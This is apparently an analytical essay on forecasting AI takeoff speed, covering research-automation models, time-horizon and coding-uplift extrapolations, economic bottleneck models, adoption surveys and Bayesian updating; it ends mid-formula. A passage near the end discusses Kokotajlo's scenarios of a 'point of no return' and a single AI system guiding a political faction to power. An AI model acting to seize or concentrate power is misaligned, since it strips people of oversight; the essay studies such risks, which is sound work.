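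Suppose each round doubles capability, the first takes 12 months, and each later round takes 20% less time than the one before. Without a minimum round length, capability reaches infinity after five years. If no round can be shorter than three months, the acceleration stops after about four years, and capability then doubles every three months. By the end of the fifth year, it has grown about 2,000-fold. Growth is exponential again, but at 16-fold a year instead of the first year's 2-fold.

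Ord broadly expects progress to start out exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI shortens each round of research, settle into a faster exponential at machine speed, and eventually level off near some ceiling. On this account, the break from the earlier trend is temporary but may still be large enough to matter. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

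Limits on parallel work could have a similar effect. Trammell argues that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. A million AI researchers would also need ways to divide their work and combine the results. The usual models still hold if these methods improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, or research speeds up without accelerating indefinitely.

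Ord also concludes from these results that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we already know the form of the growth law. For example, if monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and the pattern continued, it would be superexponential but remain finite at every date, even though the first few months might look like the approach to a singularity.

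### Tasks that need real-world feedback

Narayanan and Kapoor's view suggests that AI research may never reach the critical value in any of these models. Developers may learn what works on the last tasks only through weeks or months of actual use. The automated share would then stay below 1, some errors would go unrepaired because no quick test reveals them, and the generation time would include the wait for results.

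Some evidence supports this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. The poor judgment that Redwood Research describes is also a weakness in tasks with ambiguous goals and slow feedback.

Cunningham and colleagues show how progress on the easier tasks could stall. Suppose a training process has two parts that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even infinite improvement in that part would only halve the total computing power needed. They call the resulting temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also suggest that if AI gets much better at optimising algorithms but not at other work, AI research could accelerate with little effect on the economy. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* likewise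 argues that self-improvement, though real, does not lead to a fast takeoff.

Supporters of the fast view can answer that AI research depends less on the outside world than most work does. An AI agent can change a training method, run it and measure the result, all within a data centre. Chan and colleagues expect slow feedback to matter more in fields such as biology.

The size of the remaining share also matters. If 5% of research time consists of waiting for the real world, the 1/(1 − f) formula still allows a 20-fold speedup, which most people would call abrupt. The limit falls to 3-fold if the share is a third, and to 2-fold if it is half. The reply therefore supports the gradual view only if slow tasks make up a large part of AI research, not merely if some remain. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate, or on how much they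 would delay the rest.

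## When quantitative takeoff models begin to diverge

Several researchers have built computer models of the feedback between AI and AI research. A modeller enters guesses about computing power, staff and automation, and the model calculates dates for milestones such as the full automation of coding. Running the same model with slow and fast settings shows which output would differ first, and how long before the transition anyone could notice the difference.

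### Early models based on computing power

Tom Davidson published an influential model, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, in 2023. As Scott Alexander explains in his newsletter Astral Codex Ten, it ranks AI systems by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better software. A company that makes its software twice as efficient doubles its effective compute without buying more chips.

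Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of all human work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of it. He thought the second would need between 10 and a billion times as much effective compute as the first, most likely about 10,000 times. His full simulation has 16 main parameters and about 50 others, and its central estimate for takeoff is three years.

The share of work that AI could do is the first output to differ. Suppose that in two runs of the model, effective compute grows tenfold a year and AI becomes able to do all work on the same date. If going from 20% of work to all of it takes a millionfold increase in effective compute, AI reaches 20% six years before that date. If it takes a hundredfold increase, AI reaches 20% only two years before. The faster takeoff therefore has a lower share for most of the period, so a low share is no evidence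 against it. The share is also hard to observe, because it counts work that AI is capable of, whether or not anyone uses AI for it.

Most changes to the settings in Davidson's model shift the dates but still produce an explosion. Alexander could prevent the explosion by making extra researchers nearly useless or bottlenecks extremely strong, but thought such values didn't match what economists observe. A "conservative" set of values also prevented it, even with those two parameters returned to normal.

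Epoch AI's GATE model has a similar design but adds the wider economy, whose growth feeds back into AI progress. It also uses a gap between 20% and full automation, so the automated share should again differ before economic output does. With its median settings, GATE predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) presents a newer model that starts when AI can already automate AI research. Its main parameters are the initial speedup, the returns to software research, the distance to the limits of software and the diminishing returns to parallel labour. The model's scenarios first differ in the pace of software progress after the transition has begun, so it provides no advance warning.

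### The AI Futures Model

The AI 2027 team described a more detailed model in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its inputs include forecasts of a leading company's computing power and staff, and it tracks three main milestones:

- An Automated Coder can replace the company's entire coding staff.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human researcher in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It can automate all AI research.
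- A superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

According to the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the model uses time horizons only to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. The developers extend METR's trend until the time horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder, and note the effective compute at that point. They then draw a logistic curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do, which must match their estimate of coding uplift today and reach 100% at that level of effective compute.

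The result depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier. Each doubling requires d times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the one before. Growth is exponential in effective compute if d is 1 and superexponential if d is below 1. Thomas Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing d alone can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

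Lifland, one of the modellers, sets the required time horizon at 125 years of working time, about 19 doublings up from half an hour. Suppose AI is 19 doublings short, the next doubling takes 5.5 months, and effective compute grows at a constant rate. The 19 doublings then take 8.7 years if d is 1, and 4.6 years if d is 0.92, the modellers' median. The difference is larger in the full model because growth in computing power and staff slows over time, which further delays the later date.

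The time horizon is the first output to differ. In this example, the two paths differ by 9% after one year and by a factor of 2 after about 26 months, nearly two and a half years before the faster one reaches the Automated Coder. But a constant doubling time of 4.7 months would produce the same growth over the first two years as the path with d at 0.92, even though it would take 7.4 years to cover the whole distance.

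Kokotajlo, another of the modellers, faced this problem with real data. If growth is exponential and his other settings stay the same, the Automated Coder arrives five years later, in 2034. But if the recent doubling time of about four months continues, it arrives in 2030 even with exponential growth. The theory predicts an uptick a year or two before time horizons become unlimited. Kokotajlo thought the recent speed-up might be that uptick, but he thought it more likely that companies had temporarily expanded reinforcement learning.

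### Why each doubling might get easier

Lifland gives two arguments for a d below 1 in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). One is that a superintelligence would outperform people at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth must become superexponential if superintelligence is possible with finite effective compute. The other is that long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, while short ones depend more on specialised knowledge. Since general skills apply almost everywhere, extending an AI system's time horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years should be easier than extending it from one minute to two.

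A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's post objected that AI could be superhuman even if its time horizon is finite. An engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career programming does only ten years of programming, so an AI system with a longer horizon would exceed what any one person can do. The best chess programs are far better than people, yet their ratings are finite and still rising.

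One of the modellers answered with a simple comparison. Suppose a person accomplishes h₀ + h × t in t hours and an AI system accomplishes a₀ + a × t. The system knows more at the start, so a₀ is larger than h₀, but it makes slower progress, so a is smaller than h. The person catches up after:

time horizon = (a₀ − h₀) / (h − a)

If the system's head start is worth ten hours of human work and it then works at half the human pace, its time horizon is 20 hours. At 90% of the human pace the horizon is 100 hours, at 99% it is 1,000 hours, and at 100% the person never catches up. The physicist doubted the straight lines, because AI systems tend to gain less and less from extra time, and eventually gain nothing. If AI stops making progress on a problem while people continue to make it, even a very fast system has a finite horizon.

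*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* argues that the first argument partly assumes its conclusion. If superintelligence requires superexponential growth, that could equally be a reason to think the current trajectory won't lead to it. The post also questions whether the argument about general skills carries over from people to AI. Someone who does well in a week-long job trial will probably do the job well, but AI can already pass many job trials without being able to do the jobs. The post still calls superexponential growth plausible, especially inside AI companies, where projects may be easier to divide into short tasks.

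A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* objected that both arguments are about how time horizons rise with effective compute, and that neither shows that an Automated Coder needs less effective compute. Lifland replied that a very long time horizon would be direct evidence of an Automated Coder. His reply works only if we know how long that horizon must be. Kokotajlo initially chose three years, and the AI Futures Project later reported that he had lowered this to one. Lifland's figure of 125 years is about seven doublings longer than that.

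Existing data can't settle the dispute, and the modellers agreed that the recent speed-up was not strong evidence for their assumption. Lifland expects doublings to become substantially easier only when tasks take weeks or months. METR's longest measured horizon, 27 hours, is less than a working week, so on his account the time horizons observed so far should look about the same whether or not later doublings get easier.

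### After the Automated Coder

A fast takeoff in the AI Futures Model depends mostly on research taste. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and let β describe how quickly ideas get harder to find. If only research taste improves after full automation, each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. At Lifland's median values of 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the model's simulations, successive doublings get faster.

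Two runs can therefore follow almost the same path to the Automated Coder and diverge only afterwards, depending on whether research accelerates. When the model came out, Kokotajlo expected to see little evidence about takeoff speed in the following year. He thought disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about parameter values.

In the model, early automation of coding is one early clue that takeoff will be very fast. Across all simulations, 17% have doublings that speed up at least as sharply as in the original AI 2027 model. Among those that automate coding by 2027, using a slightly stricter definition, 35% do. Observing such early automation would therefore favour these very fast takeoffs by a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. But part of this connection comes from the modellers' assumption that coding ability and research taste improve together. Kokotajlo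 also suspects that a late takeoff might be faster, because companies would have accumulated more computing power by then.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Kwa wanted one that was easier to understand and didn't depend on time horizons, so his has eight. It consists of two equations:

rate of improvement of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

log(f / (1 − f)) = v × log(C × S / E)

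S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the automated share of AI research. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets L / (1 − f) of labour. The exponents α and ζ describe the returns to labour and computing power. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v describes how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

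Kwa made three deliberately conservative assumptions: time horizons don't grow superexponentially, AI never automates 100% of research, and more work on one task can't make up for too little on another, so each remaining human task can hold back overall progress. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032, and in most simulations software becomes at least 1,000 times as efficient by 2035. Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact dates, because he chose the parameters quickly.

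The automated share is the first output to differ here too. Kwa estimates that it was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, when effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year. If the share starts at 37.5% and effective compute keeps growing at that rate, the share reaches 77% after one year with his highest value of v and 52% with his lowest. The faster path reaches 99% after three years, and the slower one after more than eight. The paths are therefore 25 percentage points apart two years before the faster one reaches 99%, but that gap is no larger than Kwa's uncertainty about the starting share.

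The paths diverge later in research speed than in automated share. With α at 0.21, near the middle of Kwa's range, the larger automated share after one year makes research only about 16% faster than on the slower path.

Kwa thinks that testing the model on data from before 2026 probably isn't feasible, because the model is about the effects of automation and there was hardly any before 2025. The estimated date of 99% automation is also extremely sensitive to how much AI research was already automated in early 2025. Suppose the automated share, f, was 37.5% at the start of 2026, and the log of the odds f / (1 − f) keeps rising at the same rate as in the previous year. AI research then reaches 99% automation in late 2031 if f was 20% at the start of 2025, but in early 2041 if it was 30%. Nobody measured f in early 2025 well enough to choose between the two.

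Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. This exception is large, because someone who holds the gradual view may expect progress to hit a wall at tasks that need real-world feedback. No setting of Kwa's model makes automation level off below 100%.

### A ceiling of 100% or 105%

The AI Futures Model allows full automation of coding because its logistic curve levels off at 105% by default, and so passes 100% at a finite level of capability. The modellers set the ceiling above 100% because they expect AI to eventually become better than people at every coding task. Kwa called the figure "somewhat arbitrary", but it has large consequences.

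Take logistic curves that all start at 50% today and have the same steepness v, but different ceilings K:

f = K / (1 + (2K − 1) × e^(−vt))

In the table, v is 1 per year, so the curve with a 100% ceiling rises from 50% to 73% in the first year. The numbers in brackets are speedups, calculated as 1/(1 − f). The 90% ceiling represents a version of the gradual view in which a tenth of the work always needs people.

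| Years from now | Ceiling of 90% | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 105% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (2) | 50% (2) | 50% (2) |
| 1 | 70% (3.3) | 73% (3.7) | 75% (4.0) |
| 2 | 81% (5.3) | 88% (8.4) | 91% (11.6) |
| 2.5 | 84% (6.4) | 92% (13) | 96% (27) |
| 3.1 | 87% (7.6) | 96% (23) | 100% (no limit) |

Today the curve with the 105% ceiling is only about 5% steeper than the one with the 100% ceiling. After a year their automated shares differ by less than two percentage points. Their speedups differ more clearly, but not by a factor of 1.5 until about 11 months before the higher curve reaches full automation, or by a factor of 2 until about 7 months before. When the higher curve reaches 100%, the other is at about 96%, which limits its speedup to a factor of about 23.

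The table exaggerates the final difference, since no real task takes zero time. In the full AI Futures Model, the median coding uplift when the Automated Coder arrives is 32, not infinity. But the example shows that a forecast of full automation can depend on an assumption that present data can't test. It would be very hard today to measure the automated share accurately enough to distinguish these ceilings, and the true curve may not be logistic.

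### Extrapolating coding uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project adopted coding uplift as its preferred way to forecast the Automated Coder. The team found it easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what time horizon it would need. In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The 1 is an engineer's speed without AI, so an uplift of 2 means AI has added 100% to that speed.

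Subtracting 1 from uplift before modeling its growth affects the forecast. An earlier model by the same team assumed that uplift would rise from 1.1 to 8.5. The team meant uplift minus 1 to grow exponentially, which gives an uplift of 1.87 at the halfway point, but a programming error made uplift itself grow exponentially, which gives 3.06. According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, correcting this error moved the forecast by about nine months, even though the start and end values stayed the same.

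With D as the doubling time, the simple forecast is:

months until the Automated Coder = D × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to rise from 1 to 19. Using the full model's final uplift of 32 would add less than four months.

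The present uplift and its doubling time are much less certain. Starting with an uplift of 1.2 and a doubling time of 12 months gives a forecast of about 79 months, nearly five years longer. Changing only the starting uplift gives 33 months, while changing only the doubling time gives 51, so the doubling time matters more over this range.

Both starting values are within the range of current estimates. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 gave an average answer of 4. Anthropic's surveys showed a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling time of about two months. The team lengthened this to 3.5 months because a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far above the trend. Employees may also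 overestimate how much AI helps them.

Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on uplift, time horizons and AI company revenue gave nearly the same date, and he took this as some reason for more confidence. But he had chosen the parameters for all three, and the team acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Their agreement is therefore probably much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

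Uplift is the first output to differ in this model. The highest estimate of current uplift is nearly four times the lowest. If one path starts at an uplift of 2 and doubles every 5 months, and another starts at 1.2 and doubles every 12 months, they differ by that much only after about ten and a half months. By then, the faster path is halfway to the Automated Coder.

More accurate studies would help considerably. If researchers could measure uplift to within a factor of 1.5, they could distinguish 1.2 from 2. Two paths that both start at 2, with doubling times of 5 and 12 months, would still look alike today. But they would differ by a factor of 1.5 after seven and a half months, more than a year before the faster one reached an uplift of 20.

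## Why slow productivity growth and rising adoption fit both views

Standard economic reasoning suggests that very capable AI could have small effects on total output until it can do nearly everything. Output per worker might therefore show no early signs that AI is about to transform the economy. This limits how well economic statistics can test the two views, even though they might seem a more direct test than estimates of research speed.

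### Weak links in the economy

A restaurant with unlimited free cooking could still serve only as many meals as its waiters, tables and deliveries allowed. These are its weak links. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like engines and car bodies. When it is 1 or above, an unlimited amount of one task would be enough for unlimited output, but when it is below 1, output stays finite however much of one task is done.

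Suppose AI makes some tasks free in unlimited quantities, and these tasks account for a fraction s of all costs. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, show that if nothing else changes, then:

output after / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. If the elasticity of substitution between software and other goods (σ) is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise US output by about 2%. If σ is 0.2, the gain would be 0.5%.

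Assuming that nothing else changes is a strong assumption, because it means programmers who lose their work then produce nothing. If all the freed labour and equipment moved to the remaining tasks and worked equally well there, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). The table shows both cases for σ = 0.2.

| Share of costs that becomes free | Output if freed workers stay idle | Output if they move to other tasks |
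|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.03 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 2.4 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 18 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 316 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

In both columns, most of the gain comes near the end, much as it does when AI takes over research tasks. The second row matches an example in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19%. That figure may be a reasonable guide to the first few years, but it is a poor guide to the long run because people would eventually find other work.

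Computers are a real example of the same effect. In slides for a talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026; not the Jones whose model of research automation appeared earlier) notes that a pocket device now has over 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the early 1970s. Yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has for 150 years.

### Two simulated futures

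Jones and Tonetti first estimated how much of past growth came from automation. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

They then calculated what would have happened if firms had automated nothing new after 1950 while existing machines kept improving. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (growth that more labour and equipment can't explain) would have disappeared. Better machines help less and less if people still do the remaining tasks at nearly the same speed. But the result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation was really half as fast as estimated, the minimum yearly lead of machines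 over people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

The second half of the paper simulates a future in which automation raises output, which funds more research, which improves machines and makes further automation worthwhile. On the slow path, machines keep the 3.6-point lead they have had in private business. On the fast path, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, where the lead was 9.5 points.

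The two paths have very different growth rates:

- On the slow path, according to Jones's slides from May 2026, growth rises from 2.0% a year to 2.3%, then 2.6% and eventually 3.0%. This takes most of the century. In the March version of the paper, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075.
- On the fast path, the May figures are 4.7% at the start, 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040, up from 4.2%, 6.1% and 9.6% in March. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks.

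Jones and Tonetti also considered three ways automation could end: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The first ending leads to explosive growth. In the second, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at their own tasks. On the slow path, all three endings look the same for the next 75 years.

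### When growth would look unusual

US growth varies a lot from year to year. Suppose growth in a typical year is two percentage points above or below the average, and the years are independent. On the slow path, income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant since 2020. But 40 years of random variation would typically move income up or down by 2 × √40, or about 13%. The slow path could therefore stay within ordinary variation for four decades or more.

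The fast path would stand out much sooner. Three years of 4.7% growth would put income about 8% above the old trend, while random variation over three years is typically about 3.5%.

The fast simulation starts in 2020, and the real economy has not followed it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in US business outside farming has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. Someone who holds the fast view can accept this and expect the start in a later year, when AI can do much more. If machines everywhere began to improve like computers in 2030, growth statistics might look the same as on the slow path until then, and show an unmistakable change by about 2033.

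### Whether the calibration assumes the answer

Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model, which means they choose parameter values that make it match past data, in this case more than 40 years of automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that AI may change the parameters themselves, for example by making new ideas easier to find.

Coey also lists mechanisms that the model leaves out. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would have a strong incentive to work on the bottlenecks. The model doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. It also excludes digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. Adding any of these would probably make growth faster.

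Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) adds that the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. The post predicts robots that can do general human labour by about 2030 and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Most remaining weak links would then be things like energy rather than human work. This forecast depends on when the robots arrive at least as much as the slow path depends on history. The post attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to this timing.

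The objection is right about the slow path, which assumes that AI will continue historical patterns. That assumption is very close to the gradual view, so the result can't also be evidence for that view. The objection is weaker against the idea of weak links, because the fast path has them too and growth still explodes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions another model in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The two views disagree about how quickly AI will reach the remaining tasks, and we can't determine that from data on past machines.

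### The productivity J-curve

Even useful technology can lower measured productivity at first. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. It buys an AI system and assigns five of them to redesign procedures and train their colleagues. Output falls to 95, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The new procedures are valuable, but official statistics mostly don't count them as output.

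Two years later the redesign is finished, the five go back to their old work, and the firm produces 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 16%, from 95 to 110, although the true gain over the original 100 is only 10%. Economists call this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. Firms start at different times, so the dip would be smoother in a whole economy, and growth from other sources could hide it.

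On the gradual view, this lag could last for decades, as it did when factories switched to electric motors. Jones's slides suggest that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy.

Supporters of the fast view can accept a long lag for present AI and still expect a short one later. A system that can do a whole job requires less reorganisation than one that does half of it, and new firms can design their work around AI from the start. An entry in the writer Gwern's 'tech economics' directory also argues that delay can make the eventual change more abrupt, because companies built around human workers hold back gains that a crisis can then release all at once.

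The J-curve makes low productivity growth weaker evidence against large gains later. But firms that spent heavily on a useless technology would show the same dip, so the dip isn't evidence that large gains are coming.

### Adoption and productivity in late 2026

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7% had used it to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, and the figure rose to about 18%.

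On the new question, AI use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, used data published in October 2026 and found that the rate had reached 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees.

People who hold either view would have expected a rise in adoption like this. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish using a product from reorganising around it, and the gradual view requires only the reorganising to be slow. People who hold the fast view expect AI to become more useful before any abrupt change, so they would expect more firms to buy it. Anyone who treats short-term changes as evidence may also have to reverse their conclusion. Willison recalls a chart from September 2025 that seemed to show large firms using AI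 less, about a year before their use reached 40.7%.

Even the level of adoption is uncertain. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of the firms used AI. The Census figures differ, probably mostly because the surveys asked different questions and sampled different firms.

In the same survey, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no impact on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Tabarrok cites a similar result from the Census Bureau's survey of late 2025 and early 2026, in which 95.7% of answers reported no effect on total employment, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. These results fit both the gradual view, on which firms have not yet reorganised, and the fast view, on which AI can't yet do enough of the work.

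The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. That would be hard to see in national statistics, because productivity growth can differ by more than that from one business cycle to the next. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 1.5% a year in the 2007 to 2019 cycle and 2.3% in the current one, compared with a long-run average of 2.2% since 1947.

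In the third quarter of 2026, the latest available, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest in six years. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' preliminary estimate was 3.6%, so the revision alone added 1.3 percentage points. Productivity was up 2.4% from a year earlier, revised from the 2.1% reported in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

One year's productivity growth is weak evidence for either view. Suppose the gradual view predicts 2.2% for the year and the fast view, averaged over all its versions, predicts 2.7%. If actual growth typically differs from the prediction by 1.5 points, growth of 2.4% would be about equally likely under both views, with a likelihood ratio (fast to gradual) of 0.99. Even 4% growth would favour the fast view by a ratio of only 1.4.

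A modest fall in the labour share, the part of output that workers receive as pay, is also compatible with both views. The share would fall towards zero if AI replaced all workers, but on most of Jones and Tonetti's simulated paths it barely changes for years. In the third quarter it was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations had risen by 18.7% in a year, but profits can rise for many reasons besides automation.

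### Why adoption does not measure replacement

A business counts as an AI user in the Census survey whether it used AI for one email or for half of its work. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of executives used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

Adoption can also reach 100% without AI becoming able to do anything new. Suppose a job consists of ten equally long tasks, AI can do four of them, and the share of workers who use it rises from 10% to 100% in two years. The other six tasks still need people, so even if the four take no time, each worker produces only about 1.7 times as much as without AI. Further gains require AI that can do a fifth task, and the adoption curve doesn't show when that will arrive.

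Jones recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, argued in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their work, and cheaper scan-reading can make the rest more valuable. Jones suggests that wages can rise when 75% of a job's tasks are automated, but that they fall when all of the tasks are, as with self-driving taxis.

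Firms seem to be mostly at the stage of partial automation. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* describes Census research in which 66% of firms using AI did so mainly to assist with tasks. Checking the AI's work may be one of the last tasks to be automated. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, essential human oversight, would still limit growth.

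Fast replacement could still come later. Widespread use gives developers money and data that may help them automate the remaining tasks, and an AI that could do all ten tasks would spread quickly through firms that already used AI. Rapid adoption may therefore shorten the delay between a breakthrough and its widespread use without making the breakthrough more likely in a given year.

### Whether GDP would move first

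Kokotajlo has argued that gross domestic product (GDP) is a poor guide even to a very fast AI takeoff. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both economic growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays, so he sees no strong reason to expect them at the same time.

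In several of his scenarios, the point of no return comes before AI speeds up economic growth. Speeding up the whole economy requires AI cheap enough to replace millions of workers, as well as new factories and products, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day might be enough to guide a political faction to power. Governments in a new cold war might keep their best AI secret and off the market. Or AI might improve research tools so quickly that much more dangerous systems exist before the first tools affect growth.

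As a historical comparison, Kokotajlo also noted that European powers ruled most of the Americas by 1700, long before world economic growth took off in the nineteenth century. A critic replied that the acceleration was already visible in the leading countries. Britain's population grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, about twice as fast as the world's. Kokotajlo accepted that his example was weaker than he had thought. The exchange suggests that signs of a takeoff would appear in the output of AI companies before they appeared in national GDP.

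If Kokotajlo is right, ordinary GDP growth is almost as likely shortly before a takeoff as in a world where none is coming. A normal economy is therefore little evidence against the fast view, but it can't support that view either. He claimed that the order of takeoff and faster growth was uncertain, not that faster growth would certainly come later.

Economists who emphasise weak links reply that bottlenecks persist after the capability arrives. Jones also points to the slow progress of self-driving cars, and thinks growth could explode, "but slowly". This reply works well against anyone who expects GDP to soar as soon as AI matches human experts, but not against Kokotajlo, whose scenarios don't need the economy to grow first. Jones agrees with part of Kokotajlo's argument. In the essay version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring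 harm sooner, because damaging one link can be enough to break the chain.

More evidence about AI capabilities might not bring economists much closer to agreement. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI would progress. Two economists could agree on what an AI system can do and still expect very different growth over the following decade.

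## What a year without a break shows

If economic growth can stay ordinary until just before a takeoff, a simple test might be to watch for a sharp upward break in AI progress itself. Each year without a break is some evidence for the gradual view, but how much depends on how likely a break was in that particular year under the fast view.

### The arithmetic of uncertain timing

Suppose the acceleration has a 10% chance of starting in any year under the fast view, if it hasn't already, and almost no chance under the gradual view. The chance that a year passes without it starting is then 90% under the fast view and nearly 100% under the gradual view, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9. Someone who starts at even odds would give the fast view 47% after one such year, 42% after three and 37% after five. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 against the fast view would take 22 such years.

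If the fast view had given a 50% chance of a break in the first year, a year without one would lower the probability of that view from 50% to 33%. If it had given a 50% chance for each year that began without a break, three years without one would lower that probability to 11%.

The next table also shows what would happen if the break came. It assumes that, under the gradual view, a break has a 0.1% chance in any year.

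| Chance of a break this year under the fast view | Fast view after a quiet year | Likelihood ratio if the break comes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.8% | 10 |
| 10% | 47.4% | 100 |
| 50% | 33.4% | 500 |

A forecaster who spreads the probability of a break thinly over many years loses almost no credit when a year passes without one, but also earns less if the break comes. A forecaster who had put 50% on the year of the break would gain five times as much credit as one who had put 10% on it.

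The yearly chance of a break need not be constant. Many people who hold the fast view expect it to rise as AI takes over more research. If the chances in successive years were 1%, 4%, 10%, 20% and 30%, someone who began with 50% on the fast view would still be at 46% after three quiet years, but at 32% after five. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives a forecast of this kind. Clark, who works at Anthropic, did not expect an AI model to train its own successor from start to finish in 2026, but thought this could happen within a year or two, at least with a model less advanced than the best. If such a forecast puts the chance of a break in 2026 at 5%, a quiet 2026 moves someone from 50% to only 49%, while a quiet 2028 would count for much more.

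The yearly chance may also be unknown. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy, deals with this problem for the arrival of artificial general intelligence. As Epoch AI explains, the framework treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and lowers its estimate of that chance after every failure. In the simplest version, the chance for the next year is:

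v / (v/p + n)

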